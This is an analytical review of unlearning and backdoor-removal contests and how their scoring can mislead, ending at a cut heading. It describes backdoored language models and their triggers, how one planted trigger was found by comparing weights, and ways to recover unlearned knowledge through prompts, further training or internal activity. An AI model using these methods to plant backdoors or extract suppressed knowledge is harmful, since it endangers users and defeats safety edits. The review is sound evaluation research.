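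Teams knew about the floor, so this is plausible, but the clusters are weak evidence for it. The organisers ranked only each team's best program among those that kept the model useful, and that rule alone would move entries into the upper cluster. Models also seem to collapse and recover abruptly. Srivasthav P and Garlapati found that ten passes of gradient ascent cut MMLU to 0.284, and one gentle pass of ordinary training on the retain set brought it back to 0.511. If few settings give results in between, two clusters will appear even if no team intends it. The five leading teams scored between 0.436 and 0.485 on MMLU, so none was right at the floor.

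Tuning to the MMLU floor would not always be gaming, because the organisers wanted teams to stop before they ruined the model. It becomes gaming when a team deliberately uses up the permitted damage to gain points elsewhere. The formula rewards this, because falling from 0.494 to 0.371 on MMLU lowers the final score by only 0.041. If the same change raises the team's membership score by more than 0.123, its final score still rises.

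### Nonsense counts as forgetting

When Xu and colleagues asked their model for the email address of an invented person in the forget set, it output the digit six over and over. It still gave a correct birth date for someone in the retain set, but when they asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it output sixes again.

Xu and colleagues wrote 50 common-knowledge questions in the style of those in the forget set and found that the share of correct answers had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35. The damage barely showed on MMLU, where the merged model still scored 0.480 in their tests, probably because MMLU is multiple choice, whereas these questions require the model to write an answer. The model may have learned to answer short factual questions with sixes, whatever they were about. Xu and colleagues think this was an easy way to satisfy the training objective, since the personal data was full of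 digits.

The forgetting measures cannot penalise such answers. A row of sixes shares almost nothing with the original text, so it gets nearly full marks for forgetting. A model can also reveal a secret and still pass. If the expected answer is "1980-03-05" and the model replies "5 March 1980", exact matching counts the date as forgotten. Xu and colleagues point out that a long reply could contain somebody's email address but overlap too little with the original for ROUGE-L to detect the leak.

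An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the score may even be higher for nonsense than for readable text. To make the smaller model forget, they trained it to give false continuations of the documents in the forget set. The task score was 0.952 when these continuations were random words and fragments, and 0.632 when they were fluent text written by another language model. Chen and colleagues think ROUGE-L is probably responsible, because fluent sentences share more words and phrasing with the original. They did not test this separately, and fluent replacements may also have removed less of the original text. But if their explanation is right, a team would have lost points for trying to keep its model writing normal English.

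The winning model, from AILS-NTUA, also had problems of this kind. According to Ramakrishna and colleagues, someone reported that it produced garbage text for specific prompts. They do not say how often this happened or which prompts caused it, so it is hard to judge how serious the damage was. The model had also lost some of what it was supposed to keep, scoring only 0.493 when continuing the retained stories.

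The organisers' report concludes, in effect, that the task is not solved. It cites the garbage text and the winner's drop on MMLU, and calls the balance between utility and forgetting an open problem. It also says the other teams preserved utility but did not improve on the membership or task scores. That is unfair to ZJUKLAB, which beat the winner on both the tasks and MMLU, although producing rows of sixes is hardly a better solution.

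None of these measures compares an entry with a retrained reference. Ramakrishna and colleagues consider retraining usually too expensive for a language model, because it would mean repeating the original training. They are right about the Wikipedia biographies, which were already in the original training data. But the model learned the invented stories and people only during the organisers' additional training. Repeating that short stage with only the retain set would have produced a reasonable retrained reference for two of the three kinds of document, and a comparison with it would have exposed the rows of sixes immediately.

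## Repairing a model's answers without repairing the model

SemEval's organisers ran every edited model themselves, so any nonsensical answers they scored came from the model. The Anti-BAD Challenge scored only the answers entrants submitted, and an entrant can correct an answer without changing the model.

In the age-guessing example, an entrant who only paints over the yellow dots could submit the same ages and get the same score as one who edits the model's weights until the dots have no effect.

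### What Anti-BAD measured

Anti-BAD had three tracks with two tasks each. Entrants generated English text in the generation track, labelled English text in the classification track, and labelled text in more than 35 languages in the multilingual track. The three backdoored models for each task shared an architecture and came from open models such as Llama and Qwen. According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Call for Participation*, each backdoor used a different undisclosed method. The call asked for "model-wise defenses", and the contest's home page mentioned restoring the models' integrity, but entrants uploaded only predictions.

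The organisers published two scoring rules. Their description of the tasks gives utility minus attack success rate, with the final order decided by combining each team's ranks in the three tracks. Their results page gives the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation. Mitigation is presumably one minus the attack success rate, so that

score = √(utility × (1 − attack success rate)).

The final results almost certainly follow the second rule, because the organisers state it beside the scores and each team's overall score is the plain average of its six task scores. Combining ranks calculated from these task scores would have put trkosire in third place instead of ptrcklv.

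The two rules give different scores to an entry that ignores its input. On a task with two equally common labels, a program that always answered with the label the attacker doesn't want would be right on half the clean inputs, and no attack would succeed. It would score 50 by subtraction but 71 by the geometric mean.

AIST_ICT won with a score of 90.98, higher than the clean reference's 87.45. This is odd if the score measures removal, because a perfectly repaired model should score about the same as one that never needed repair.

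| Task | AIST_ICT (first) | UNIST (second) | Baseline | Clean reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation 1 | 90.86 | 91.29 | 91.20 | 87.29 |
| Generation 2 | 92.43 | 92.79 | 92.87 | 89.44 |
| Classification 1 | 95.49 | 87.26 | 75.73 | 88.15 |
| Classification 2 | 95.83 | 87.64 | 75.20 | 91.86 |
| Multilingual 1 | 95.08 | 95.11 | 89.47 | 96.82 |
| Multilingual 2 | 76.21 | 68.33 | 62.44 | 71.14 |

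AIST_ICT's lead over UNIST comes entirely from the two classification tasks and the second multilingual task. It scored slightly below the organisers' baseline on both generation tasks. Ranked by average score on those two tasks, nidala (seventh overall) came first, the baseline would have come third, and AIST_ICT, the overall winner, came sixth of nine. Many entries beat the clean reference on generation and AIST_ICT beat it on classification, but probably for different reasons.

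### Why averaging backdoored models works

The baseline comes from *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024), which averages the weights of several models. The models must share an architecture so that each weight has a counterpart in the others. Because all of them have learned the same ordinary task, the averaged model can still do it, while averaging dilutes a backdoor that only one of them has.

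Arora and colleagues tested this on a small language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One of their backdoors used rare words as triggers and succeeded every time. Averaging the backdoored model with one clean model cut the attack success rate to 59.3%. Averaging it with four other backdoored models instead cut the rate to 17.3%, and adding the clean model to those five cut it to 12.7%. The number of models evidently matters more than whether they are clean, provided that their backdoors differ. Averaging two models leaves half of the change that created the backdoor, while averaging five leaves a fifth.

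The clean model's attack success rate on the same inputs was 8.6%, because it sometimes mislabels a review in the way the attacker wanted. For another attack, the rate after averaging was 47.5%, which would look like failure if we didn't know that the clean model's rate was 41.4%. That attack's trigger words already tend to go with the target label, so they sway even a model that has never been attacked. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison, and Anti-BAD's organisers were right to publish one.

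Weight averaging does change the model. Somebody could download the averaged weights, test them with new triggers and use them without special precautions. But the method requires several models of the same kind, with backdoors that don't overlap. Arora and colleagues suggest getting them from public collections. Attackers can also build backdoors that survive merging, as *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes.

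With only three models per task, each of Anti-BAD's backdoors kept a third of its original change, and the baseline scored only about 75 on the classification tasks. Two teams, chrisbot77 and nidala, matched the baseline's score of 75.20 exactly on the second classification task, so they probably used the baseline unchanged there.

### How an entry could beat a clean model

The baseline has no input filter and no extra training data, so its lead over the clean reference on the generation tasks must come from averaging or from some weakness in the reference. Researchers merged models to improve ordinary performance before anyone used the technique against backdoors, and the clean reference is a single model for each task. The gain isn't reliable, since in the development phase the baseline beat the clean reference on one generation task and lost to it on the other.

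Such a gain is consistent with removal but doesn't prove it, because better writing on clean inputs can raise the score even if the backdoor still works on some triggered ones. The organisers could have settled this by publishing utility and attack success separately.

Averaging cannot explain the results on the two classification tasks, where the baseline scored 12 and 17 points below the clean reference. AIST_ICT was the only entry to beat the reference on either task. Under the geometric mean, a score of 95.49 requires utility of at least 91% and an attack success rate of at most 9%.

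An entrant could combine the models' answers instead of their weights, by running all three backdoored models on every input and taking a majority vote. If an input contains the trigger for one model, that model gives the attacker's answer, and the other two, which have never learned that trigger, usually outvote it. Voting also improves ordinary accuracy. If three models were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time. Real models share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Voting is a sensible defence for a user who can run three models, but all three still have their backdoors.

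Filtering inputs could do even better, because a filter can use information that a clean model lacks. Arora and colleagues made their triggered test inputs from examples that did not belong to the attacker's target label. In a two-label task, a filter that detects the trigger can therefore give the right answer without processing the rest of the text, whereas a clean model has to classify the text and will sometimes get it wrong.

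Arora and colleagues compared weight averaging with several other defences, including DAN, which looks for triggered inputs by comparing a model's internal activity on each input with its activity on clean examples. On a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, DAN had a lower attack success rate than the clean model. The last column below shows the result of applying Anti-BAD's formula to their figures, assuming that the clean model was right on 90% of ordinary inputs.

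| Defence | Accuracy on clean inputs | Attack success rate | Score by Anti-BAD's formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.5% | 98.9% | 10 |
| Weight averaging | 88.9% | 26.5% | 81 |
| Clean model | 90% (assumed) | 15.4% | 87 |
| DAN (filter) | 87.9% | 3.2% | 92 |

The filter wins even though it is slightly worse at the ordinary task and removes nothing from the weights. If Anti-BAD measured attacks in a similar way, a filter could have produced the kind of result that AIST_ICT got. A similar measure is plausible because Qiongkai Xu, one of the organisers' two contacts, co-wrote the paper.

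An entrant could also have labelled the inputs with a stronger language model and ignored the backdoored models. The published rules limit computing time in the test phase but do not explicitly forbid this. The results would show only that the stronger model is good at the task.

AIST_ICT may instead have removed the backdoors from the weights and improved the models at the same time, for instance by training them further on clean text. This more favourable explanation fits the scores just as well as a filter does.

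### What the code check can settle

The Anti-BAD Challenge's results page does not describe any team's method, and the reports that the top three teams had to send the organisers do not seem to be public. The organisers also promised to keep submitted code private and use it only for verification.

If a program reproduces the submitted answers within the limits on time and hardware, the team did not label the inputs by hand or rely on a large computing cluster. But reproducing the answers cannot show that the program repaired a model, because a program that takes a majority vote or strips out suspicious words also reproduces its answers perfectly.

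The organisers could check this by reading the code to see whether the program writes a new set of weights and answers using only those weights. It is less clear what they would have done if it didn't. The rules say that solutions in the test phase "are expected to emphasize parameter-space analysis" (analysis of the weights), which sounds more like a preference than a condition for winning. Outsiders who see only the ranking don't know how AIST_ICT beat a clean model, though the organisers may.

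### Wrong answers that count as repairs

Anti-BAD measured utility only on clean inputs. On triggered inputs it measured whether the attack succeeded, so a useless answer scored as well as a correct one. In the age-guessing example, the model's answer for a photograph of a thirty-year-old with a yellow dot would count as repaired if it was "under 10".

*why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how a test of generated text can overstate a repair's success. The experimenter trained two chat models to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to any question accompanied by the words "Current Year: 2024", then applied a published repair method. The method finds the internal signal associated with the backdoor and subtracts it at one layer while the model runs. In one of the models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, this appeared to remove 95% of the backdoor's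 effect. However, only replies containing the exact planted sentence were counted as failures. At the layer with the best score, 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that", and these were counted as successful repairs.

The experimenter then had another language model judge whether each reply was a good answer. Even at the best layer by this measure, only 30% of replies to triggered questions were good, compared with an expected 66% for a model without the backdoor. By this measure, the method had removed 46% of the backdoor's effect. The best layer also depended on the measure used. Subtracting the signal at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as subtracting it at layer 20, the best layer on the exact-phrase test.

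The IEEE Trojan Removal Competition addressed this by scoring poisoned accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get the correct label, alongside accuracy on clean inputs and attack success. IEEE Computer Society (2023) reports that the winning team, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, reached 98.14% poisoned accuracy with an attack success rate of 0.12%. Under 2% of triggered inputs therefore got another wrong label. The competition also found that many classic methods overcorrect and damage the model. Researchers had tended to miss this damage because they did not measure poisoned accuracy.

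Measuring poisoned accuracy would expose the model that labels a thirty-year-old "under 10", but not an entrant who paints over the dots, because the predicted ages would then be correct.

### TrojAI counted filters as repairs

A US government research programme on backdoors, TrojAI, accepted filters openly. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe how its evaluators gave each team's program a model and sometimes a few examples. The program returned a repaired model, and the team could add steps that processed inputs before the model saw them or changed its outputs afterwards. The evaluators ran the whole package and calculated

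fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before] × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

In a 2024 round on image classifiers, simple pruning, which deletes some of the weights, got a fidelity of 0.52. A method from the research institute SRI scored 0.79 without pruning anything. It used a separate small network to compare the classifier's internal activity on each image with its activity on 300 clean images, and rejected images that looked suspicious. A version that corrected the internal activity instead of rejecting the image scored 0.97.

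Pruning also damaged clean models far more, leaving them with 51% accuracy, compared with 98% for the correction method. But naive pruning is a weak baseline, and other TrojAI teams developed better ways to change the weights. One makes a network forget everything by training it on random labels, then reteaches it the ordinary task. The published comparison does not include these methods, so it doesn't show that filters beat weight editing in general.

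TrojAI's results for language models were much worse. The best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52, and 66% of attacks on its models still succeeded. An entrant who returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43, because TrojAI gave full marks for attack reduction on every model without a backdoor, and the published averages imply that about 43% of the models had none.

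Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. They recommend using filters and weight editing together. This is reasonable advice for an organisation that runs its own models, but a single score for the combination is less informative about how well each method works.

### Finding a trigger that works is not finding the planted one

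Some contests have asked entrants to find a backdoor's trigger instead of removing the backdoor. The organisers know what they planted, so they can check whether good behaviour on a test reflects knowledge of the actual backdoor.

In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 at NeurIPS, the organisers trained language models to produce 100 harmful texts, each in response to any of ten planted triggers. Entrants received all 100 texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The final score averaged two measures, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. The first was how reliably an entrant's triggers produced the harmful texts. The second, recall, was how closely each planted trigger matched the entrant's nearest guess, judged by shared sequences of words.

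The winning team scored 0.987 on producing the texts and 0.167 on recall. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the example triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17 on recall through accidental overlap. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) puts this baseline at about 0.14. The winners had learned almost nothing about the planted triggers, even though they could almost always make the model misbehave.

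Many different strings can make a model produce the same text. Entrants searched for a trigger by changing one piece of text at a time and keeping changes that made the harmful output more likely. When they started this search from a planted trigger, it often moved to a different string that worked better. The organisers tried to plant the triggers more firmly in the final models but only partly succeeded. Entrants knew every harmful text in advance and had examples of genuine triggers, advantages that a real defender would probably lack.

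A 2024 contest at SaTML went better. Rando, Croce and colleagues planted one trigger in each of five chat models that otherwise refused harmful requests (*Competition Report*, 2024). Adding the trigger to a request made the model comply. For each model, entrants had to find a short string that made its answers as harmful as possible. Krystof Mitka found the exact text of one planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", and submitted another without its final exclamation mark.

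Mitka did this by examining the weights. A language model stores a list of numbers for each piece of text in its vocabulary, and training changes the numbers for pieces that appear often. All five models started from the same original, so Mitka could compare them to find pieces whose numbers had changed unusually in one model. For one model, the comparison turned up "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. The organisers had also hinted that some triggers were readable English. Someone with a single suspect model would not have the other four to compare it with.

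On the model with the apple juice trigger, Mitka found the exact planted trigger, but another team, TML, got a better score with a string that has no piece of text in common with it. The organisers' safety measure, on which lower means more harmful answers, averaged −7.09 with TML's string and −5.18 with the planted trigger. Anyone judging by behaviour alone would wrongly conclude that TML had come closer to finding the backdoor.

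A defender might search a model for triggers, find one that works, and train the model to ignore it. The planted trigger could be a completely different string and still work. A contest that tests a repaired model only with the planted trigger may likewise miss other strings that still produce the same harmful behaviour.

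## Whether rankings hold when the conditions change

Even if a score measures removal properly, a method can win because it happens to suit one dataset, model or way of measuring. A ranking is stable if the entries keep the same order when the organisers score the same contest more carefully. It transfers if they keep that order on another dataset, model or measure of forgetting.

A stable ranking may not hold on other datasets. Suppose method A scores 0.10 on the age-guessing model and method B scores 0.08, and A scores higher in all of a thousand repeated measurements. The organisers can be confident that A is better on those faces. But if A relies on a setting that only suits ten age groups, B may score higher on every other dataset, and more measurements on the same faces would not reveal this.

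### Fragile rankings in medical imaging

Researchers in medical imaging have studied in more detail how stable contest rankings are. In many of their contests, programs outline an organ in a scan and are ranked by how closely their outlines match an expert's. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) rescored 56 outlining tasks from 2015.

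For each task, researchers drew 1,000 random samples of the test scans, allowing repeats, and ranked the programs again on each sample. First place was stable in only 21% of the tasks when they ranked programs by the overlap between outlines, and in 11% when they used the largest gap between outlines (the Hausdorff distance). In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if the organisers had left out a single scan, depending on which one.

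Small changes to the measure also affected rankings. In one task, switching to a version of the Hausdorff distance that ignores the largest 5% of gaps moved the program ranked last of ten to first. Changing the expert changed the ranking in 15% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the measure, though there were only 13 comparisons.

These contests were small, with a median of 20 test cases across the field, so they don't show that a contest with hundreds of test photographs would be equally fragile. Anti-BAD, which averages scores over six tasks, is a closer match. Its winner, AIST_ICT, would still have beaten the runner-up, UNIST, no matter which single task the organisers had dropped.

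Organisers can run such checks themselves, using free software that Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021) offer in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*. But Maier-Hein and colleagues warn that even a robust ranking would not necessarily support broad conclusions, partly because it is often hard to tell which part of a winning method made it better.

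### Scoring the NeurIPS entries again

The NeurIPS leaderboard used one estimate of each entry's score, based on 512 edited models that all came from the same original. For their report, Triantafillou and colleagues used 1,024 edited and 1,024 retrained models for each estimate, and repeated the estimate 20 times to get margins of error. They compared four ways of doing this, which differ mainly in the number of models to train.

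| Set-up | Original models | Retrained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One original for everything, as in the contest | 1 | 1,024 |
| The same originals and retrained models in every repeat | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Random draws from a shared pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| New models for every repeat | 20,480 | 20,480 |

The last set-up is statistically the cleanest, because no two estimates share a model. Fanchuan, the winning entry, had a lower forgetting quality in the contest's low-compute set-up than in the fuller ones. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that this is because Fanchuan adds no noise of its own. The models it edits from one original probably vary too little to cover the range of retrained models, and the organisers may also have picked an unlucky original. Fanchuan therefore seems to have won even though the contest's set-up put it at a disadvantage.

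Otherwise, the set-ups gave similar estimates and ranked the methods the same way. Training about a thousand original models once was nearly as informative as training twenty thousand, which is useful for anyone planning another contest.

The organisers also checked whether their attacks were overfitting. In the contest, they chose the cut-offs that best separated edited from retrained models and measured the error rates on those same models, so some cut-offs would have worked well only by luck. When they instead chose the cut-offs on one set of 1,024 models of each kind and tested them on another, the attacks did a little worse and every method looked slightly better at forgetting, but the methods ranked in the same order.

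This is good evidence that the order is stable, but it ranks methods by forgetting quality alone and differs from the leaderboard. Sebastian and Forget, which came fourth and eighth in the contest, had the best forgetting quality. The photographs that were hardest to forget also differed between the two methods, so which one looks better might change if different people asked for deletion. The re-analysis could not rule this out, because its set-ups varied the number of models but kept the same forget set.

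### Other measures on the same faces

The order of the leading methods also depends on the measure of forgetting. One measure, the accuracy gap, is the difference between an edited model's accuracy on the forget set and a retrained model's. The contest's baseline, which only trains the model further on the retain set, got 93.6% of the faces in the forget set right, while retrained models got 85.6%, a gap of eight percentage points. The baseline also did badly on forgetting quality.

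The two measures can disagree because the accuracy gap counts only right and wrong answers. A model could match a retrained one on accuracy while being far more confident about the faces it had seen, and the contest's attacks could detect that difference.

Triantafillou and colleagues also tried a simple membership inference attack. They trained a classifier to tell the forget set from unseen test photographs using the size of the edited model's errors on each photograph. The classifier might do better than guessing even on a perfectly edited model, because the forget set came mostly from one age group and could differ from the test photographs anyway. They therefore compared the classifier's accuracy on edited models with its accuracy on retrained ones.

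On this measure, Sebastian did not have the clear lead it had on forgetting quality. But the margins of error were wide even with 500 models of each kind, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking depends on the measure.

### From faces to handwriting

To test the methods on new data, the organisers used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters. The model had to identify 62 characters, in a scenario where some of the writers had withdrawn their handwriting. The organisers cut the collection to 30,400 images, about the size of the face dataset, and used the same kind of network to give the methods' settings the best chance of carrying over. A failure here is therefore more informative than a success.

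Each method ran first with its settings unchanged, then again after light tuning, which meant trying three values for each of three settings. Only some of the leading entries beat the older methods. After light tuning, Random Label, an older method that trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set and then repairs it on the retain set, beat several leading entries.

Sebastian was by far the best method with unchanged settings. Triantafillou and colleagues think this may be because it is simple. Little in its procedure depends on what the images show.

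Fanchuan did much worse. The organisers tried 27 combinations of learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and found none that worked well. More extensive tuning might have made it work, and the organisers say it could also change the order of the other methods. But anyone who had chosen Fanchuan because it won the contest would have had to do that extra tuning.

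The Seif method could not run on FEMNIST in its original form, because its extra weighting of the most common age group assumes exactly ten groups. The organisers replaced this step with ordinary training. When they made a similar replacement on the original face dataset, Seif's score fell only slightly, within the margin of error. The weighting seems tailored to one dataset, but it probably contributed little to Seif's third place.

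Transfer to other data matters partly because checking a method takes so much computation. A company that edits its model to avoid retraining it once would have to retrain it hundreds of times to measure forgetting quality the way the contest did. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that this would defeat the purpose of editing the model unless the company could rely on a check that someone had already done on other data.

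### Later tests on other images and text

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) have since tested the contest methods more widely in *Deep Unlearn*. They compared 18 methods, including seven high-ranking contest entries, on five image datasets and two kinds of network. They searched 300 combinations of settings for each method, compared with the 27 that the organisers tried. They found the contest's best-performing method "less reliable" across datasets and networks.

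Two other contest methods, which Cadet and colleagues call Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, did well throughout, including against a strong membership inference attack that examines each example separately. Judging by their names, the first is evidently Kookmin, which came second, and the other is the part of the fifth-placed entry that transposes the network's filters. That part's later success is reassuring because the entry's other part imitated a retrained model's errors.

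The contest's baseline, further training on the retain set, also proved reliable once Cadet and colleagues had found good settings for it. The organisers had run it for a single pass at one fixed learning rate, so some of the leading entries' advantage over the baseline may have come from better tuning.

*MUBox* reports less favourable results. It tests 23 methods, four of them from the contest, on six kinds of request. These include requests covering randomly selected images, a whole class, the images the model had learned best, and images an attacker had poisoned. Even contest winners did well on some kinds of request and badly on others.

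*MUBox* ran every method with the settings from its original publication. Contest entrants had probably tuned those settings on faces, so an entry's poor result could come from the settings as much as from the method. Cadet and colleagues tuned each method and found two contest entries that worked consistently, which suggests that settings explain part of the problem, but they didn't test the same range of requests as *MUBox*.

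Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, used the top three contest methods and retuned them for each dataset. They wanted to save time by skipping examples that had barely affected the model, but their results also allow a comparison between first-placed Fanchuan and second-placed Kookmin.

Each method was tested on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with twelve simple membership inference attacks, which try to tell forgotten images from images the model never saw. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Eleven of the attacks scored closer to 50% against Kookmin (49% to 54%) than against Fanchuan (53% to 70%). The twelfth was right about 95% of the time against both. Either both methods left obvious traces of the forgotten images, or those images differed from the unseen ones in some other way. Running the same attack on a model retrained without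 the forgotten images would show which.

Kookmin also did less damage than Fanchuan when the researchers removed a whole class from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Its best run took 72 seconds and left the model with 82.8% accuracy on test images, compared with 141 seconds and 75.1% for Fanchuan's best run.

The result was reversed on text. When Kleiman and colleagues tested the methods on a language model that sorts Yahoo Answers questions by topic, only Fanchuan was effective. Kookmin and Seif probably failed because they work mainly by changing convolution weights, which this model does not have. Which of the three methods works best therefore depends on the type of model being edited.

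Kleiman and colleagues also calculated the contest's own score for Fanchuan, and got 0.019 on CIFAR-10 and 0.011 on CIFAR-100. These scores are not comparable with the 0.102 that the eighth-placed team reported in the contest, because Kleiman and colleagues used 20 models of each kind instead of 512. With 20 models, a rule that makes one mistake of each kind gives an ε of only about 2.9, compared with 6.2 in the contest. They could not use the contest's dataset of faces because it is no longer free, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check the original ranking.

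### SemEval's two models

In SemEval-2025 Task 4, Ramakrishna and colleagues tested whether rankings transfer by running the entries on two language models, one with seven billion weights and the other with one billion. These are the five leading teams on the smaller model.

| Team | Place, larger model | Place, smaller model | Tasks | Membership | MMLU | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
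| AILS-NTUA | 1 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.242 | 0.688 |
| SHA256 | Disqualified | 2 | 0.973 | 0.741 | 0.243 | 0.652 |
| Atyaephyra | Below 5 | 3 | 0.887 | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.586 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 4 | 4 | 0.412 | 0.793 | 0.250 | 0.485 |
| ZJUKLAB | 2 | 5 | 0.915 | 0.292 | 0.243 | 0.483 |

Ramakrishna and colleagues call the two sets of results "largely consistent" because three teams are in the top five on both. That overlap is fairly weak evidence. If 14 teams had valid entries on both models and the two rankings were unrelated, at least three teams would appear in both top fives about 20% of the time. With all 24 teams, the figure would be about 4%.

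Several of the changes in rank have little to do with how well a method works on a smaller model, so the changes are not strong evidence against transfer either. Atyaephyra rose because the team fixed the bug that had stopped its program early. ZJUKLAB fell from second to fifth although its final score hardly changed (0.487 to 0.483). Mr. Snuffleupagus came fourth both times, but its model behaved quite differently the second time, with its membership score rising from 0.256 to 0.793.

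SHA256 was disqualified on the larger model for scoring below the minimum on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It rose in the ranking for the smaller model because the minimum did not apply there. The smaller model scored close to chance on MMLU before anyone edited it.

MMLU was therefore almost useless for comparing entries on the smaller model. Guessing scores about 0.25, and all five leading teams scored between 0.242 and 0.250, which added about 0.08 to each team's final score. The order depended almost entirely on the tasks and the membership test, which measured forgetting and how well the entries kept the retained documents. SHA256's second place does not show that its method spares general knowledge in small models, because MMLU could detect almost none in this model to begin with.

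The two rankings also compare teams, and a team did not always use the same method for both models. GIL-IIMAS UNAM, for example, trained the larger model in reverse on the forget set and then normally on the retain set. For the smaller model, it estimated how learning the forget set had changed the weights and subtracted that change.

AILS-NTUA's result is the best evidence of transfer in this contest. It came first on both models, with membership scores of 0.847 and 0.857, while most teams' membership scores on the larger model were close to zero. But both are OLMo models, and the organisers had trained them to memorise the same kinds of document. The result supports using the method on an OLMo model of another size, but it is much weaker evidence about other language models or other kinds of text.

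## Whether the removed knowledge can be recovered

A method could rank first on every dataset and measure of forgetting and still leave the unwanted knowledge in the model. Contest organisers mostly test an edited model with questions, photographs or triggers chosen in advance. Someone who wants the knowledge back can ask in other ways, keep asking, or train the model a little further. A recovery test imitates these attempts, so its result depends on the resources the tester assumes that person has.

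| Recovery test | What the attacker needs | How it can overstate recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded questions | Access to the model's answers | A good guess can look like a leak |
| Persuasive prompts | Many attempts and a way to recognise the right answer | Repeated attempts turn up lucky guesses |
| Brief further training | The weights, or a service that trains the model for customers | The training can teach the answers |
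| Access to internal activity | The weights, and sometimes the original model | Parts copied from the original can carry the knowledge |

An attacker can use persuasive prompts to try to get the model to answer, for example by claiming authority or asking it to play a role. An attacker who can change the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it calculates between its input and its answer, may be able to undo whatever blocks the answer.

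Further training is usually the most powerful of the four attacks. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Che, Casper and colleagues on attacks that manipulate a model directly. That work suggests that further training tends to recover at least as much knowledge as prompts do, or as methods that search the model's internal activity. A model that resists further training would therefore probably resist the other attacks too. But a company that never releases its weights may reasonably worry more about prompts.

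### Detecting who asked to be forgotten

A membership inference attack can breach someone's privacy without recovering any of the forgotten data, for example by showing that a clinic's model was trained on that person's scan.

Many such attacks measure average success over the whole forget set, as SemEval's did. Hayes and colleagues (2024) adapted their attack to each example. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing unlearning methods were more vulnerable to this attack.

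As with the NeurIPS score, an average can hide the people at greatest risk, because a model memorises some examples much more than others. For example, an age predictor may give the same answer for a typical face whether or not it was trained on that face, but it may have had to memorise the face of a seventy-year-old who looks forty.

Naderloui and colleagues targeted examples likely to be vulnerable, while Hayes and colleagues had chosen theirs at random. The attacker in the Naderloui study can query only the finished model but knows how the developer trained and edited it. The attacker can therefore build practice models, some of which learn an example and then unlearn it, while others never see it. By comparing the real model's answers with those of the practice models, the attacker can judge whether the real model is more likely to have unlearned the example or never seen it.

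The attack identified at least 20% of the images forgotten using a method based on gradient ascent in two standard collections, while wrongly flagging only 1% of the images that the model had never seen. It identified up to 54% of forgotten seven-word sequences from Wikipedia at the same error rate.

If the attacker tests 1,000 forgotten images and 1,000 unseen ones, the attack at the lower rate flags 200 forgotten images and 10 unseen ones, so about 95% of the images it flags are forgotten ones. It classifies only 59.5% of all 2,000 images correctly, so it would look fairly harmless in a report of average accuracy. These results describe the examples at greatest risk, not the danger to a typical person.

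### Reworded questions and the case against benchmarks

Much of the research on unlearning in language models relies on a few benchmarks. One is TOFU, which has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Another is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, argue that unlearning benchmarks are limited measures at best and misleading at worst. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models and found that 82% used separate sets of questions for what the model should forget and what it should retain. The TOFU and WMDP benchmarks alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

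The assumed attacker was the weakest reasonable one, somebody who asks sensible questions on the benchmark's own topic and in its own language. Even so, small changes to the questions brought back supposedly forgotten information or ruined answers the model should have kept.

Part of the problem is that the benchmarks use separate questions to test what a model should forget and what it should remember. For example, a model that has to forget one invented author and remember another may pass when asked about each separately, but give both birthplaces, or neither, when one question mentions both. Thaker and colleagues found that questions linking the two kinds of knowledge, even loosely, could cause catastrophic failures.

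Critics also complain that developers can fit a method to the test questions. For some benchmarks, those questions are the only definition of what the model should forget.

Thaker and colleagues accept that all tests of language models are fragile, since rewording a question or reordering the options can change any model's score, but they point out that the consequences differ. A single answer that reveals somebody's address is a breach of privacy, which is more serious than the nuisance of an unreliable answer about chemistry. They also found that unlearning can make a model more vulnerable to such changes to the questions.

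The WMDP paper warned that testing on the benchmark alone could give a false sense of safety. This is a fair defence of the benchmark's creators, but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that used only WMDP to evaluate unlearning.

SemEval's private documents avoided part of the problem, but the contest still tested forgotten and retained documents separately. It also did not detect the damage that made ZJUKLAB's model output rows of sixes.

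### Persuasive prompts after near-perfect scores

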